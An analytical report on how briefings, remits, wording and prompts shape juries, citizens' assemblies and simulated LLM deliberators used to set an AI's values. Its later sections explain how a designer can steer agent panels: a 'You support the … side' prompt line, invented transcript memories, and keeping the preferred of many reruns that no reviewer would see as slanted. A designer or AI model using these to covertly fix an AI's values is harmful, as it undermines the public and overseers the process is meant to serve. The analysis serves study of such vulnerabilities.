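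A review of earlier studies found that evenly split juries in criminal trials acquitted about four times as often as they convicted. Jurors must presume innocence and convict only if they have no reasonable doubt, so a juror who wants to acquit can win by showing that reasonable doubt exists. How strongly juries lean towards acquittal appears to depend on the judge's instructions. The writer of a briefing could create a similar advantage by telling the deliberators to give future people less weight unless the case for equal weight is beyond reasonable doubt. This would help the side arguing for less weight, even if it changed nobody's initial opinion.

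News coverage before a trial can weaken the presumption of innocence. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) showed some mock jurors emotional publicity about the case. Among their juries that were evenly split at first, six convicted, four acquitted and eight could not agree. With less emotional publicity, none convicted, two acquitted and nine could not agree. Christine Ruva and Christina Guenther found a similar pattern in *From the Shadows into the Light* (2015), where some mock jurors read hostile news stories a week before watching the trial. Deliberation reduced guilty verdicts among jurors who hadn't read the stories, but it didn't remove the bias of those who had. Those jurors brought up the stories despite instructions to ignore them, and they rarely corrected one another.

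Instructions about the order of discussion can matter too. Greenberg, Williams and O'Brien (1986) found that mock jurors gave harsher verdicts when told to consider the harshest verdict first. Davis and colleagues (1984) found order effects in mock juries deciding several charges against one defendant, so group discussion doesn't reliably remove such effects. A designer who lists the permitted answers has to put them in some order, and the deliberators will probably start at the top.

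The best evidence that discussion cancels a slanted start comes from Kaplan and Miller (1978). Their mock jurors saw a trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer had been obnoxious. After they had talked for ten minutes in juries of twelve, there was no significant difference. Kaplan argues that jurors know they should ignore a lawyer's manners, so they talk about the evidence instead, and what they learn from one another dilutes the bias.

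Kerr and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation. Kaplan and Miller had made the evidence either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned towards the same verdict. When most jurors already agree, majority rule suppresses a slant even if discussion doesn't improve anyone's reasoning. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) explains that, on this account, Kaplan and Miller's conclusion should hold only for relatively extreme cases.

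When a question divides people evenly, discussion should still reduce the bias if Kaplan is right, but increase it if Kerr and colleagues are right. MacCoun's results favour the second prediction. The results of a third experiment, by Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), are less clear. They gave mock jurors inadmissible evidence that helped either the prosecution or the defence. Among individual jurors, the conviction rate was 53 percent with the pro-prosecution evidence and 38 percent with the pro-defence evidence. Among juries, the rates were 39 and 21 percent. Deliberation made jurors more lenient in both cases, but the inadmissible evidence had about as much effect as before.

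### What everyone already knows

Discussion could counteract a one-sided briefing if each deliberator contributed facts that the others lacked. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups do this. They asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining information about the candidates was neutral.

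Some groups received all of this information. Two-thirds of their members preferred A before any discussion, and 83 percent of the groups chose A. In other groups, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, a different two for each person. Each member also read about all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. Together, the four members still had enough information to see that A was best. This arrangement is called a hidden profile.

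Before talking, 61 percent of these students preferred B and 25 percent preferred A. Discussion could have corrected this, but 71 percent of the groups chose B and 24 percent chose A, even though the students had been warned in the instructions that others might have different information. Individual support for B rose to 75 percent afterwards. Members' recall improved mainly for the winner's good points, which most of them had already known.

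Probability explains some of this. If each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one person knows comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up 76 percent of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they prefer, and the slanted information has already shaped their preferences.

Later studies confirm the pattern. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A meta-analysis of 65 studies (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members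 all had full information.

In the company's deliberation, all twelve people read the same forty-page briefing. Its contents are shared information, so they will come up more often than a fact that only one person remembers from a past job, and each mention will seem to confirm what the briefing says. This gives the briefing's writer an advantage, even if nobody trusts the briefing more than their own memory.

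A thousand years of deliberation would remove part of this advantage. If a fact known to one person has a 30 percent chance of coming up in a meeting, it has a 97 percent chance of coming up in at least one of ten meetings. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment had a single meeting and little reason to continue once they agreed. Simulated deliberators could keep talking until they had shared everything they know, although they might have formed firm opinions by then.

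### When members have met different frames

The most encouraging experiments on framing put people who had read different things in the same group. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had participants read an article about campaign finance reform. One version emphasized free speech and the other emphasized the influence of special interests, a technique called emphasis framing. The version people read affected their opinions if they didn't discuss the article or discussed it only with others who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that contained readers of both versions.

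Druckman found similar results for equivalence framing in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), which included the disease problem. Discussion in mixed groups greatly weakened the effect of wording, as did reading the opposite wording. The contrast was sharpest in *Group diversity and decision quality* (2011), where groups whose members had all seen the same frame showed a larger framing effect than individuals did, and mixed groups showed none.

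Discussion tends to cancel a slant when the members begin with different slants, and to preserve or amplify it when they begin with the same one. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, discussion among people who had read the same article left their slant unchanged, presumably because nobody had a reason to raise the consideration that the article had omitted.

Having different slants in the group isn't always enough either. In another version of Stasser and Titus's experiment, two members of each group read descriptions that favoured B and the other two read descriptions that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to make the groups look more carefully at all the candidates, but only 12 percent chose A, no improvement on the groups where everyone's information favoured B. In both versions, every group that chose A had at least two members who already preferred A when the discussion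 began. A group probably can't recover a view that the opening materials disadvantage unless some members hold it at the start and are willing to argue for it.

If the company briefs half of its deliberators on the drawbacks of protecting future people and the other half on the benefits, discussion may well cancel the difference. It is less likely to produce the view that how much a person counts should depend on whether they will exist regardless of what the AI does, unless a deliberator already holds it. The mixed groups in Druckman's experiments had an easier task than coming up with a new view, because their members had between them already seen both frames.

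Most proposals for value-defining deliberation give everyone the same opening materials, and under that condition discussion preserves or amplifies a slant. Leake's idea of running fifty chains from different prompts comes closer to a mixed group, because another chain then combines their results. But whoever writes the prompts also chooses the mixture. If the 101 independent voters from the earlier example are split as evenly as possible between the wording that gives each a 45 percent chance of voting yes and the wording that gives each a 55 percent chance, the chance of a yes verdict is about 50 percent. If 70 of them read the second wording, it is about 65 percent, though it would still be true to say that the panel had read both.

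## How much do the remit and briefing shape a citizens' assembly's verdict?

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are the closest thing in public life to a value-defining deliberation. They usually give every member the same question and briefing, so discussion may preserve a slant in either one. Organizers recruit a group of citizens, usually by lot, give them material to study and time to discuss it, and present the result as what the public would think if it had looked into the matter. Political scientists call such groups mini-publics. A deliberative poll typically lasts a weekend and ends with a private questionnaire. A citizens' assembly meets over several weeks and agrees on recommendations, and a citizens' jury is usually a smaller version of an assembly.

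### Who writes the materials?

The people who commission or design a mini-public usually write its remit, the task it is given. Pfeffer (2024), in *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, describes several arrangements. The Scottish government commissioned a climate assembly and had a legal duty to respond to its report within six months. A civil-society group started the German assembly, and no politician had promised to respond. Finland's assembly was asked to appraise 14 policy proposals that the government had already drafted.

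The Jefferson Center, an American organization that registered the name "Citizens Jury", sets up a committee of four to ten people with differing views to advise on the jury's task, agenda and witnesses. But *Framing a Deliberation* (Barisione, 2012) points out that the committee can only advise.

Jurors in the Australian city of Geelong had more freedom. After the city's council was dismissed, the state government commissioned a jury of 100 residents. According to MosaicLab's *Democracy in Geelong*, the jury's remit included the question "How do we want to be democratically represented by a future council?" This question was open, but it still presupposed that Geelong would have a council again. newDemocracy's *Learnings from Geelong* (2022) records that the jurors also heard from experts of their own choosing.

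### A balanced briefing on pensions

Barisione examines the deliberative frame, which is how organizers present an issue, including what it is about, what is at stake and which options exist. People who accept the frame tend to draw further conclusions from it, such as what caused the problem, who is responsible and what would fix it. Barisione argues that a frame can determine the outcome even if the procedure is formally sound, no participant notices the frame and no organizer intends it.

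To find the frame, Barisione first examines who organizes and sponsors the event, where it takes place and who selects the experts. Barisione then examines the briefing's title, opening sentences and closing questions, and which facts, policies and arguments it includes.

Barisione applied this method to *Tomorrow's Europe*, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels for two days in 2007. Notre Europe, a think tank that describes itself as committed to European integration, coordinated the poll and drafted the briefing. It consulted members of the European Parliament from four of the eight political groups. Barisione notes that none of the four was likely to hold positions the European Commission would consider unacceptable. But the groups left out included the mainstream European People's Party as well as the radical left and the far right.

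The pages on pensions emphasised cost, although they listed arguments for and against each of four approaches. They opened with a warning that Europe was ageing and that fewer working people would have to support the costs of pensions and health care. The only two items under "Facts" were the relative decline in the working-age population and the ageing of the population as a whole. One of the closing questions was how to avoid unbearably high contributions and taxes. Of the 18 arguments, only the last four mentioned things like fairness, physically demanding jobs or the risk of ending up poor.

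The briefing presented all four approaches as solutions, which assumed that some reform was necessary. The first aimed to change the population and spared pensioners, while the other three all required some sacrifice from them. The grouping mattered too, because the first approach combined a higher birth rate, more immigration and more movement within the EU, which Barisione says could have been separate approaches. Three options out of six would then have spared pensioners, instead of one out of four.

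By the end of the poll, opposition to raising the retirement age had fallen from 66 percent to 42 percent, the largest shift on any of the dozens of opinion questions. Barisione considers whether participants learned the facts and found the case for a higher retirement age convincing, or whether the frame led them to that view. Only an experiment could separate these explanations. Barisione nevertheless concludes that the materials seriously violated the conditions under which the better argument could win. That conclusion seems too strong, because ageing does affect the cost of pensions and any short briefing has to choose a starting point. Participants could also have raised fairness themselves in their small groups, which an analysis of the documents would not detect.

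The 24-point fall doesn't measure the briefing's influence either, because it compares opinions before and after one briefing, whereas sensitivity compares the results of two different briefings. Suppose a rival briefing had opened with the working lives of builders and nurses. If opposition had still fallen to 42 percent, a random participant's answer would have zero sensitivity to the change of briefing, despite the large shift in opinion. If opposition had stayed at 66 percent, the sensitivity would be 0.24, although anyone who saw only the rival poll would have concluded that its briefing had no effect.

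A frame can also be so vague that nobody objects to it. In the master's thesis *Breaking with consensus frames*, Mathys (2023) studied a Swiss assembly of 85 citizens who spent six months on food policy in 2022. The experts presented the subject in terms of sustainability, which nearly everybody supports and can interpret as they like. Mathys argues that this vagueness left room for tactical interests, reproduced existing power structures inside the assembly and gave it little potential to change the food system.

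### Reading or talking?

If opinions change mostly while people take in information, the organizers have a lot of influence, because they choose most of that information. If the change comes from discussion, the participants have more of the influence.

The best-known evidence comes from a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road in the far north of Queensland. The report *Deliberation in the Wilderness* describes how twelve residents spent four days in January 2000 considering how to manage the road. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They attributed much of this to "deliberation within", the thinking people do on their own as they take in evidence. In each of three later juries on wind farms, information also had the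 largest effect on opinions, although the size and direction of the change depended on who was on the jury.

Before the Bloomfield jury met, the jurors were thinking mainly about damage to the reef and access for the local community, and campaigners had repeated the claim about the reef for years. A fuller briefing may have weakened this existing view of the issue, so the result doesn't mean that the organizers introduced a slant. The study also had only twelve jurors and no control group, and because the information came first, it had the first chance to change their minds.

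Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues designed a better test, published as *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). In March 2002, 132 residents of the New Haven, Connecticut, area took part in a deliberative poll on the future of the local airport and on whether towns should share the property taxes from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both issues beforehand. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport and the other half discussed tax sharing. Everyone then answered a questionnaire, switched topics for the afternoon, and returned to both on Sunday.

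The table shows their average opinion of tax sharing on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean they preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to each town keeping its own revenue.

| | Before the poll | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

People who had the briefing but had not yet discussed tax sharing in a session hardly changed their opinion of it. Once they discussed it, their opinions changed about as much as the others' had. The order of the topics made almost no difference to the two halves' final opinions.

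Opinions on the airport changed less, and much of the change seems to have happened before the weekend. By Saturday lunchtime, people who had discussed the airport had moved 0.17 from expanding its services towards ending them, compared with 0.09 for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has larger effects on issues people have not already thought about. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on expanding the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times. A question such as how much weight an AI should give to people not yet born is probably more like tax sharing in this respect.

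Many New Haven participants may not have absorbed the briefing, which could explain why it had so little effect by itself on views about tax sharing, a result that seems to contradict Bloomfield. By Saturday lunchtime, correct answers to two factual questions about tax sharing had risen only from 27 to 34 percent among those who started with the airport, but from 24 to 64 percent among those who had discussed tax sharing. A simulated deliberator that reads every page would probably respond more to the text. The sessions also included time with a panel of policy experts and advocates selected by the organizers, so the effect of "deliberation" in New Haven is partly the effect of that panel.

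In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of briefing material, solitary thought and discussion more cleanly. In 2017, they recruited several hundred constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. One group discussed the issue online with a guide and short videos. A second group watched the same videos alone and completed a questionnaire that required them to weigh the same trade-offs. A control group could watch the videos or skip them. Solitary thought had clear benefits over mere access to the material, and the overall effect of group discussion was almost twice as large.

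These benefits included knowledge, satisfaction with the experience and self-reported changes of mind. We cannot tell from the experiment whether discussion made people less dependent on the guide, because everyone who discussed immigration had the same guide.

### Choosing the witnesses

An experiment in Finland tested whether the order in which people hear different kinds of experts affects their conclusions. In March 2021, researchers held an online mini-public on the country's measures against COVID-19. One group of 35 people questioned a law professor and a sociologist on the first day, and an epidemiologist and a senior doctor on the second. Another 35 questioned the same experts in the opposite order. Participants wrote their own questions in small groups.

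The experts framed the issue differently. The lawyer and the sociologist spoke more about basic rights and inequality, while the health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules. Participants asked each pair about its own field. After hearing the health experts, the second group became more supportive of binding restrictions as opposed to recommendations, but this shift disappeared the next day after they heard the lawyer and the sociologist. Neither the experts' field nor their order had a statistically significant effect on a 0-to-50 index of support for five specific restrictions.

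This is mildly reassuring about order, but the experiment was small. Given how widely opinions varied at the start, the two groups' average scores would have had to differ by about 5.5 points to be statistically significant, though comparing how much each person changed can detect somewhat smaller effects. The experiment is also weak evidence about leaving witnesses out, because everybody had heard all four by the end. The first day's results are more relevant, since each group had then heard only one side. The temporary shift towards binding rules suggests that an assembly with only health experts might have ended up stricter, but the shift appeared on just one of the three general statements that the researchers analysed.

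### Narrow and open remits

Pfeffer interviewed 14 people who had organized, commissioned, advised or studied climate assemblies, and drew up ten principles for setting an agenda. Some of the principles conflict. People who want an assembly to help a willing government tend to prefer a narrow remit, because it gives members time to examine each proposal and produces results officials can use. People who think the government itself is the obstacle prefer an open remit, so that members can challenge the government's assumptions.

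An open remit does not always give members more power. Many assemblies have produced long lists of proposals, some with over a hundred. The UK's climate assembly split its members into subgroups to cover more topics, and officials doubted that its recommendations were representative because so few people had worked on each. A government can also ignore one awkward proposal in a hundred more easily than one in ten. Some of the power then passes from whoever wrote the remit to the people who decide what to do with the answers. Germany's assembly on nutrition was limited to nine recommendations, which was meant to force its members to set priorities.

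The same problem could arise in a deliberation about an AI's values. If the deliberators can write whatever they like, they might return a hundred conflicting principles, and the designer would need another rule to turn them into a goal. A narrow question avoids this, but only because the designer has already decided which trade-offs matter.

An open remit can still produce useful results. According to MosaicLab, the firm that ran the Geelong jury's meetings, the authorities implemented or supported all 13 of the jury's recommendations. France's climate assembly, convened on behalf of the president, had a lot of freedom to develop its own ideas. It proposed making it a crime to destroy ecosystems, which suggests that members can go well beyond a sponsor's plans if the remit lets them.

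Several of Pfeffer's interviewees thought some issues were too technical for citizens, while others said that none were. The disagreement depended on what the organizers ask. Experts are better placed to say which mix of power stations would make electricity cheapest, but citizens can say how much low prices should count against fairness or emissions. If the remit asks only for the cheapest mix, the organizers have already made that value judgment for the citizens.

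### Asking the public about an AI's values

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. They called the project Collective Constitutional AI, after Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Participants used Polis, an online platform where they could vote on short statements and add their own, but not reply to one another.

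The organizers supplied 21 seed statements, which gave the first participants something to vote on and showed everyone what a suitable statement looked like. Participants then submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organizers removed unsuitable statements, such as irrelevant ones and duplicates, combined similar ones, and turned those with broad support into principles. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution. The organizers estimated that about half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic had written.

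The seeds made up less than 2 percent of the statements, so their direct effect was probably limited. But they were there from the start, so they had more time to collect votes than statements submitted late. They also served as examples. If all the seeds are short rules about how a chatbot should answer, participants will probably write more short rules, and may not think to propose that the rules should vary between countries or that somebody other than the company should enforce them. The organizers used only one set of seeds, so nobody knows how much a different set would have changed the constitution.

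Other companies have since consulted the public in different ways. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from four countries, who could draw on briefing materials, experts and one another. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. These prompts and answers served as the remit. OpenAI then compared the rankings with its own rules for its models.

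### One assembly, one remit

Researchers have almost never given one assembly's task to a second group with a different remit. Recent experiments with real mini-publics tend to vary something else. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combines experiments on 13 citizens' panels in five US states, with more than 10,000 voters. Each panel had studied a ballot measure and written a one-page statement about it. The researchers randomly chose which voters would read the statement, and found that reading it improved their knowledge. They did not vary what the panels had heard. If a panel's briefing slants its statement, the slant may therefore reach many more people than the panel itself, but these experiments cannot show whether that happens.

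Comparing assemblies that happened to have different remits doesn't isolate the remit's effect. The Finnish and French climate assemblies differed in how much freedom they had, but also in their members, their political setting and the reasons they were set up. A government that expects citizens to agree with it may feel safer giving them an open question.

Organizers also have reasons not to experiment. Farrar and colleagues explain that treating some participants differently could give them a worse experience, and would leave fewer people from whom to estimate what the public thinks. They avoided both problems by varying only the order of the two topics, so everyone discussed both.

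An experiment on assemblies' collective verdicts would also have to be very large, because each assembly produces only one verdict. Suppose a change of remit raises the probability of some recommendation from 40 to 60 percent, a sensitivity of 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 97 assemblies with each remit, or more than 19,000 people if each assembly had 100 members. Simulated panels are much cheaper to repeat, and researchers have already built one modelled on South Korea's Shin-Kori poll about nuclear power.

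## What happens when simulated deliberators are given different opening materials?

In July 2017, South Korea suspended the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, while a panel of citizens considered whether to finish them. The organizers interviewed about 20,000 people by phone and invited 500 to take part, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, describes the 70-page sourcebook that participants received. The organizing committee wrote two of its four chapters, and each side of the dispute wrote one. *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) reports that 59.5 percent of 471 members favoured finishing the reactors in the final vote. The panel also recommended gradually reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung,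 a German political foundation.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) repeated the poll with six language models. Each model simulated 498 agents, each based on the record of a real person who had answered the first telephone survey. The agent's description gave that person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents chose a side, read a short summary of each side's arguments, chose again, and then discussed the question for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side wanted to finish building the reactors.

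| | At the start | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel's views shifted more than they appear to here. The share of undecided members fell from 35.8 to 3.3 percent, so support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37 to 57 percent of all members.

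Reading the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by almost 28 points in Qwen, while the real panel's support rose slightly over the same stage. The two summaries were each about 340 Korean characters long. The case for finishing covered money already spent, electricity prices, jobs and emissions. The case for stopping opened with the Fukushima accident and mentioned a recent earthquake and the 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres of the site. Another pair of summaries, equally accurate and equally matched in length, might have raised support instead. Jang and colleagues tried only this pair, so the 28-point drop doesn't show how much support varies with the choice of summaries.

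Jang and colleagues changed the opening materials once, because all six models knew what the real panel had recommended. The repeat simulation used an invented name for the plant, no date, and vaguer descriptions of nearby places. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel. But final support fell by 26 points from the original runs in GPT-6-luna, 17 in Claude-Haiku and 7 in GPT-6-sol, while it changed by 2 points or less in the other three. A random GPT-6-luna agent's final answer therefore had a sensitivity of about 0.26 to these changes, which left the arguments almost intact. Support was below half in both versions, so the majority's verdict stayed the same. Removing names from a briefing also removes whatever the reader associates with them, so it may not make the briefing neutral.

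### What moved the agents

In a second version of the simulation, each agent saw only its own earlier contributions, so the agents could not influence one another. Final support differed from that in the ordinary discussion by at most 9 points. Jang and colleagues had found a similar result in an earlier experiment, where agents with Korean personas discussed policy questions in groups of six, with three on each side. Nearly half of the agents changed sides within three rounds. For five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same on average when agents could not see one another's arguments.

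Jang and colleagues also varied the agents' starting opinions. Some groups of six GPT-6-sol agents began all on one side, some all on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended with similar opinions, sometimes with a majority for a view that nobody in the group had held at the start. There were exceptions, such as when GPT-4.1-mini agents discussed whether to expand childcare or improve the school curriculum. Their groups ended with six agents for childcare if all had started there, and three if none had. More often, groups moved to the side that most personas had chosen when surveyed alone. A designer who packed such a panel with people of one opinion would therefore often gain little, and the choice of model would matter more.

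A single line in the prompt had a much larger effect than the other participants did. When the prompt for an agent's first contribution included the words "You support the … side", between 0 and 27 percent of agents later changed sides, depending on the model and on how the side had been chosen, compared with 40 to 50 percent without the line. In the Shin-Kori simulation, Jang and colleagues used this line to tell each agent what the real respondent had answered in the first survey. Many agents had already reached the opposite view when they received it, and at least 88 percent of those agents ended on the side it named.

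| Final support for finishing the reactors (%) | Discussion | No contact | Discussion, position stated | Discussion, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 | 43.2 |

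In five of the six models, the line turned a majority against finishing the reactors into a narrow majority in favor. The agents may have read it as an instruction. A designer could include such a line in good faith, as an accurate report of a deliberator's earlier view, and it would still lead many deliberators to keep that view.

The agents were also more likely to change their position when an argument was presented as their own. Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current position under different labels. Between 10 and 57 percent of agents switched sides, depending on the model, when the label attributed the argument to another participant, and between 81 and 93 percent did when it attributed the argument to the agent's own last turn. The designer of a simulation writes the transcript that the agents remember, and so can give them false memories of what they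 said a minute ago, which nobody can do to the members of a real assembly.

Other simulated deliberators have rarely changed their positions. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreates the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. The simulated jury failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 trials. Juries of GPT-4o agents averaged at most one vote change per trial. Juries of Llama-4-Scout agents averaged two, and six when told to weigh all the evidence fairly and update their positions. The study is small, with two models and three trials per condition. Most of the agents' descriptions also included an initial vote, much like the line in Jang and colleagues' prompts. Removing that vote made the Llama agents more flexible, but not the GPT-4o agents.

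The designer has at least as much power when the deliberators are stubborn. If twelve agents keep the opinions in their descriptions, whoever wrote the descriptions has largely settled the vote. If the rules require unanimity and the agents' starting opinions differ, the default outcome takes effect.

### Two wordings of one vote

The largest effect of wording comes from a test without any discussion. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine that every living human must choose option A or option B. Each model answered 20 times under each of two wordings. B made up 4.3 percent of answers under the first wording and 68.8 percent under the second.

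Wang and Zhang present the wordings as logically equivalent, so it is worth checking what each one states.

| Share of people choosing B | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half | Those who chose A survive, and those who chose B die | Those who chose B die |
| Exactly half | Those who chose A survive, and the threat to those who chose B does not apply | No outcome stated |
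| More than half | Those who chose A survive, and the threat to those who chose B does not apply | Everyone survives |

The second wording leaves out an exact tie, which Wang and Zhang count in their own check as a case where everyone survives. With billions of voters, a tie is so unlikely that its omission can hardly explain the result. More importantly, the first wording states that anyone who chooses A survives, whatever the others do, while readers of the second have to work this out. The second wording states that everyone survives if B wins, which the first only implies. Because each text draws attention to a different good outcome, the experiment mixes equivalence framing with emphasis framing.

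Some models refused to choose. If refusal counts as a third answer, the sensitivity to the change in wording is 0.69. If people voted in the same proportions as the models, the few who chose B under the first wording would die, while everybody would survive under the second.

The gap between the two wordings varied widely by model. Mistral's model never chose B under the first wording and always chose it under the second. DeepSeek's model chose B 25 percent of the time under the first and 35 percent under the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was also smaller when models reasoned before answering. B's share rose from 0.3 to 25.4 percent with reasoning and from 5.4 to 81.1 percent without it. The two groups of answers may have come from different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

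*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides stronger evidence that reasoning helps. The researchers gave 20 models choices between gambles for money. Models trained to reason were almost unaffected by the order of the options or by whether the choices were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to both, and more sensitive to gain and loss wording than the 360 people who faced the same choices. The researchers compared related versions of open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

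That training suits gambles because a model can calculate the average payoff, which is the same under either wording. Calculation can't settle whether to risk one's life in the hope that most others will too, which may be why a 25-point gap remained among the reasoning answers in Wang and Zhang's game. It also can't settle how much weight to give people not yet born.

Reading more can also reduce the effect of a question's wording, though it makes the choice of reading matter more. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave problems like the disease problem to models that answered without reasoning. Loss wording made them pick the safe option less often than gain wording did, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. The models could then open cards with further details, such as costs and side effects, before choosing. With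 four cards, GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew slightly, from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they gave models a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. Where the gap shrank, some of the question writer's influence may have passed to the card writer.

*Framing Matters* (2026), a study of three small models, reports that plain paraphrases changed about a fifth of decisions, while value-laden versions changed up to 36 percent on average. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models answer inconsistently about the same facts when the assumption built into a question changes. The hypothetical company's rival question, which asks how much living people should give up for people who may never exist, assumes that the living should give up something.

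### Committees that branch

A trivial change of wording can lead a group of models to a different recommendation. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy problems for 20 rounds and recommend one of three options. They removed all randomness, so running the same text twice produced the same discussion word for word. For each of 12 problems, they prepared 20 versions with the same facts and options, of which ten were rephrasings and nine changed only the formatting.

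The discussions diverged, and the committees often reached different recommendations. When the same agents judged without discussion, the version they had read often affected their decisions less. Shimao and colleagues suspect that the discussions diverged partly because the agents reused earlier arguments. In related runs on commercial models, results varied even when the text stayed the same, but they varied less when agents saw only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen.

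This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' rooms, which started far apart and ended close together, perhaps because the model strongly favoured one answer to most of their questions. Contact between agents made the most difference on the one question that divided the personas. A model with a strong leaning can return a discussion to its favoured answer from almost any start, but on a balanced question a small influence may decide the outcome.

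The later paper *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) examined how one small change can redirect a committee. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring next word or piece of a word, and sometimes the two best candidates are almost tied. The experimenters slightly changed the numbers inside a small model (7 billion parameters) rather than the wording of the problem. This changed the text that followed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the candidates were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one had a clear lead.

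Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered texts. All 15 discussions stayed different from the original. Four led to a changed preference or decision, including three that ended with a different final decision. All 16 replays without a displacement matched the original exactly. Because the experimenters selected these 15 cases, the results don't show how often such changes happen. They do show how a stray adjective could affect the outcome, since it can tip one near-tie and every later speaker reads the result.

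### Keeping the best of many runs

A simulation's designer can try many openings and submit the one whose verdict they prefer. How much they gain depends on how many openings they try and how widely the verdicts vary.

Suppose the weight that the company's simulated deliberators give future people is normally distributed across all admissible wordings, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. About two-thirds of wordings then lead to a weight between 0.45 and 0.55. A designer who wants a high weight tries several wordings at random and keeps the one that gives the highest.

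| Wordings tried | Best result, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.69 |

The first hundred tries raise the weight by 2.5 standard deviations, and the next 9,900 add only about 1.3. The designer's power therefore depends much more on how widely the verdicts vary than on the number of runs. If the standard deviation were 0.01, even 10,000 tries would raise the weight only to 0.54. Averaging the verdicts from all the wordings, instead of keeping one, would bring the weight back to about 0.5.

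If chance within each run adds as much variation as the wording does, the best of 100 runs will have a weight of about 0.68, but half of that gain is luck. Rerunning the winning wording with new random numbers would give about 0.59 on average. A designer who may also choose the random numbers keeps the full gain.

Searching over wordings works even better when there are only a few possible verdicts. If a committee must recommend one of three options, and its most common recommendation appears under only 40 percent of wordings, then each of the other two must appear under at least 20 percent. A designer who tries ten random wordings has at least an 89 percent chance of getting whichever option they want. The committee's fragility therefore gives control, and not just influence, to a designer who can rerun it. None of the ten wordings needs to be slanted, so a reviewer who sees only the chosen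 one has nothing to object to.

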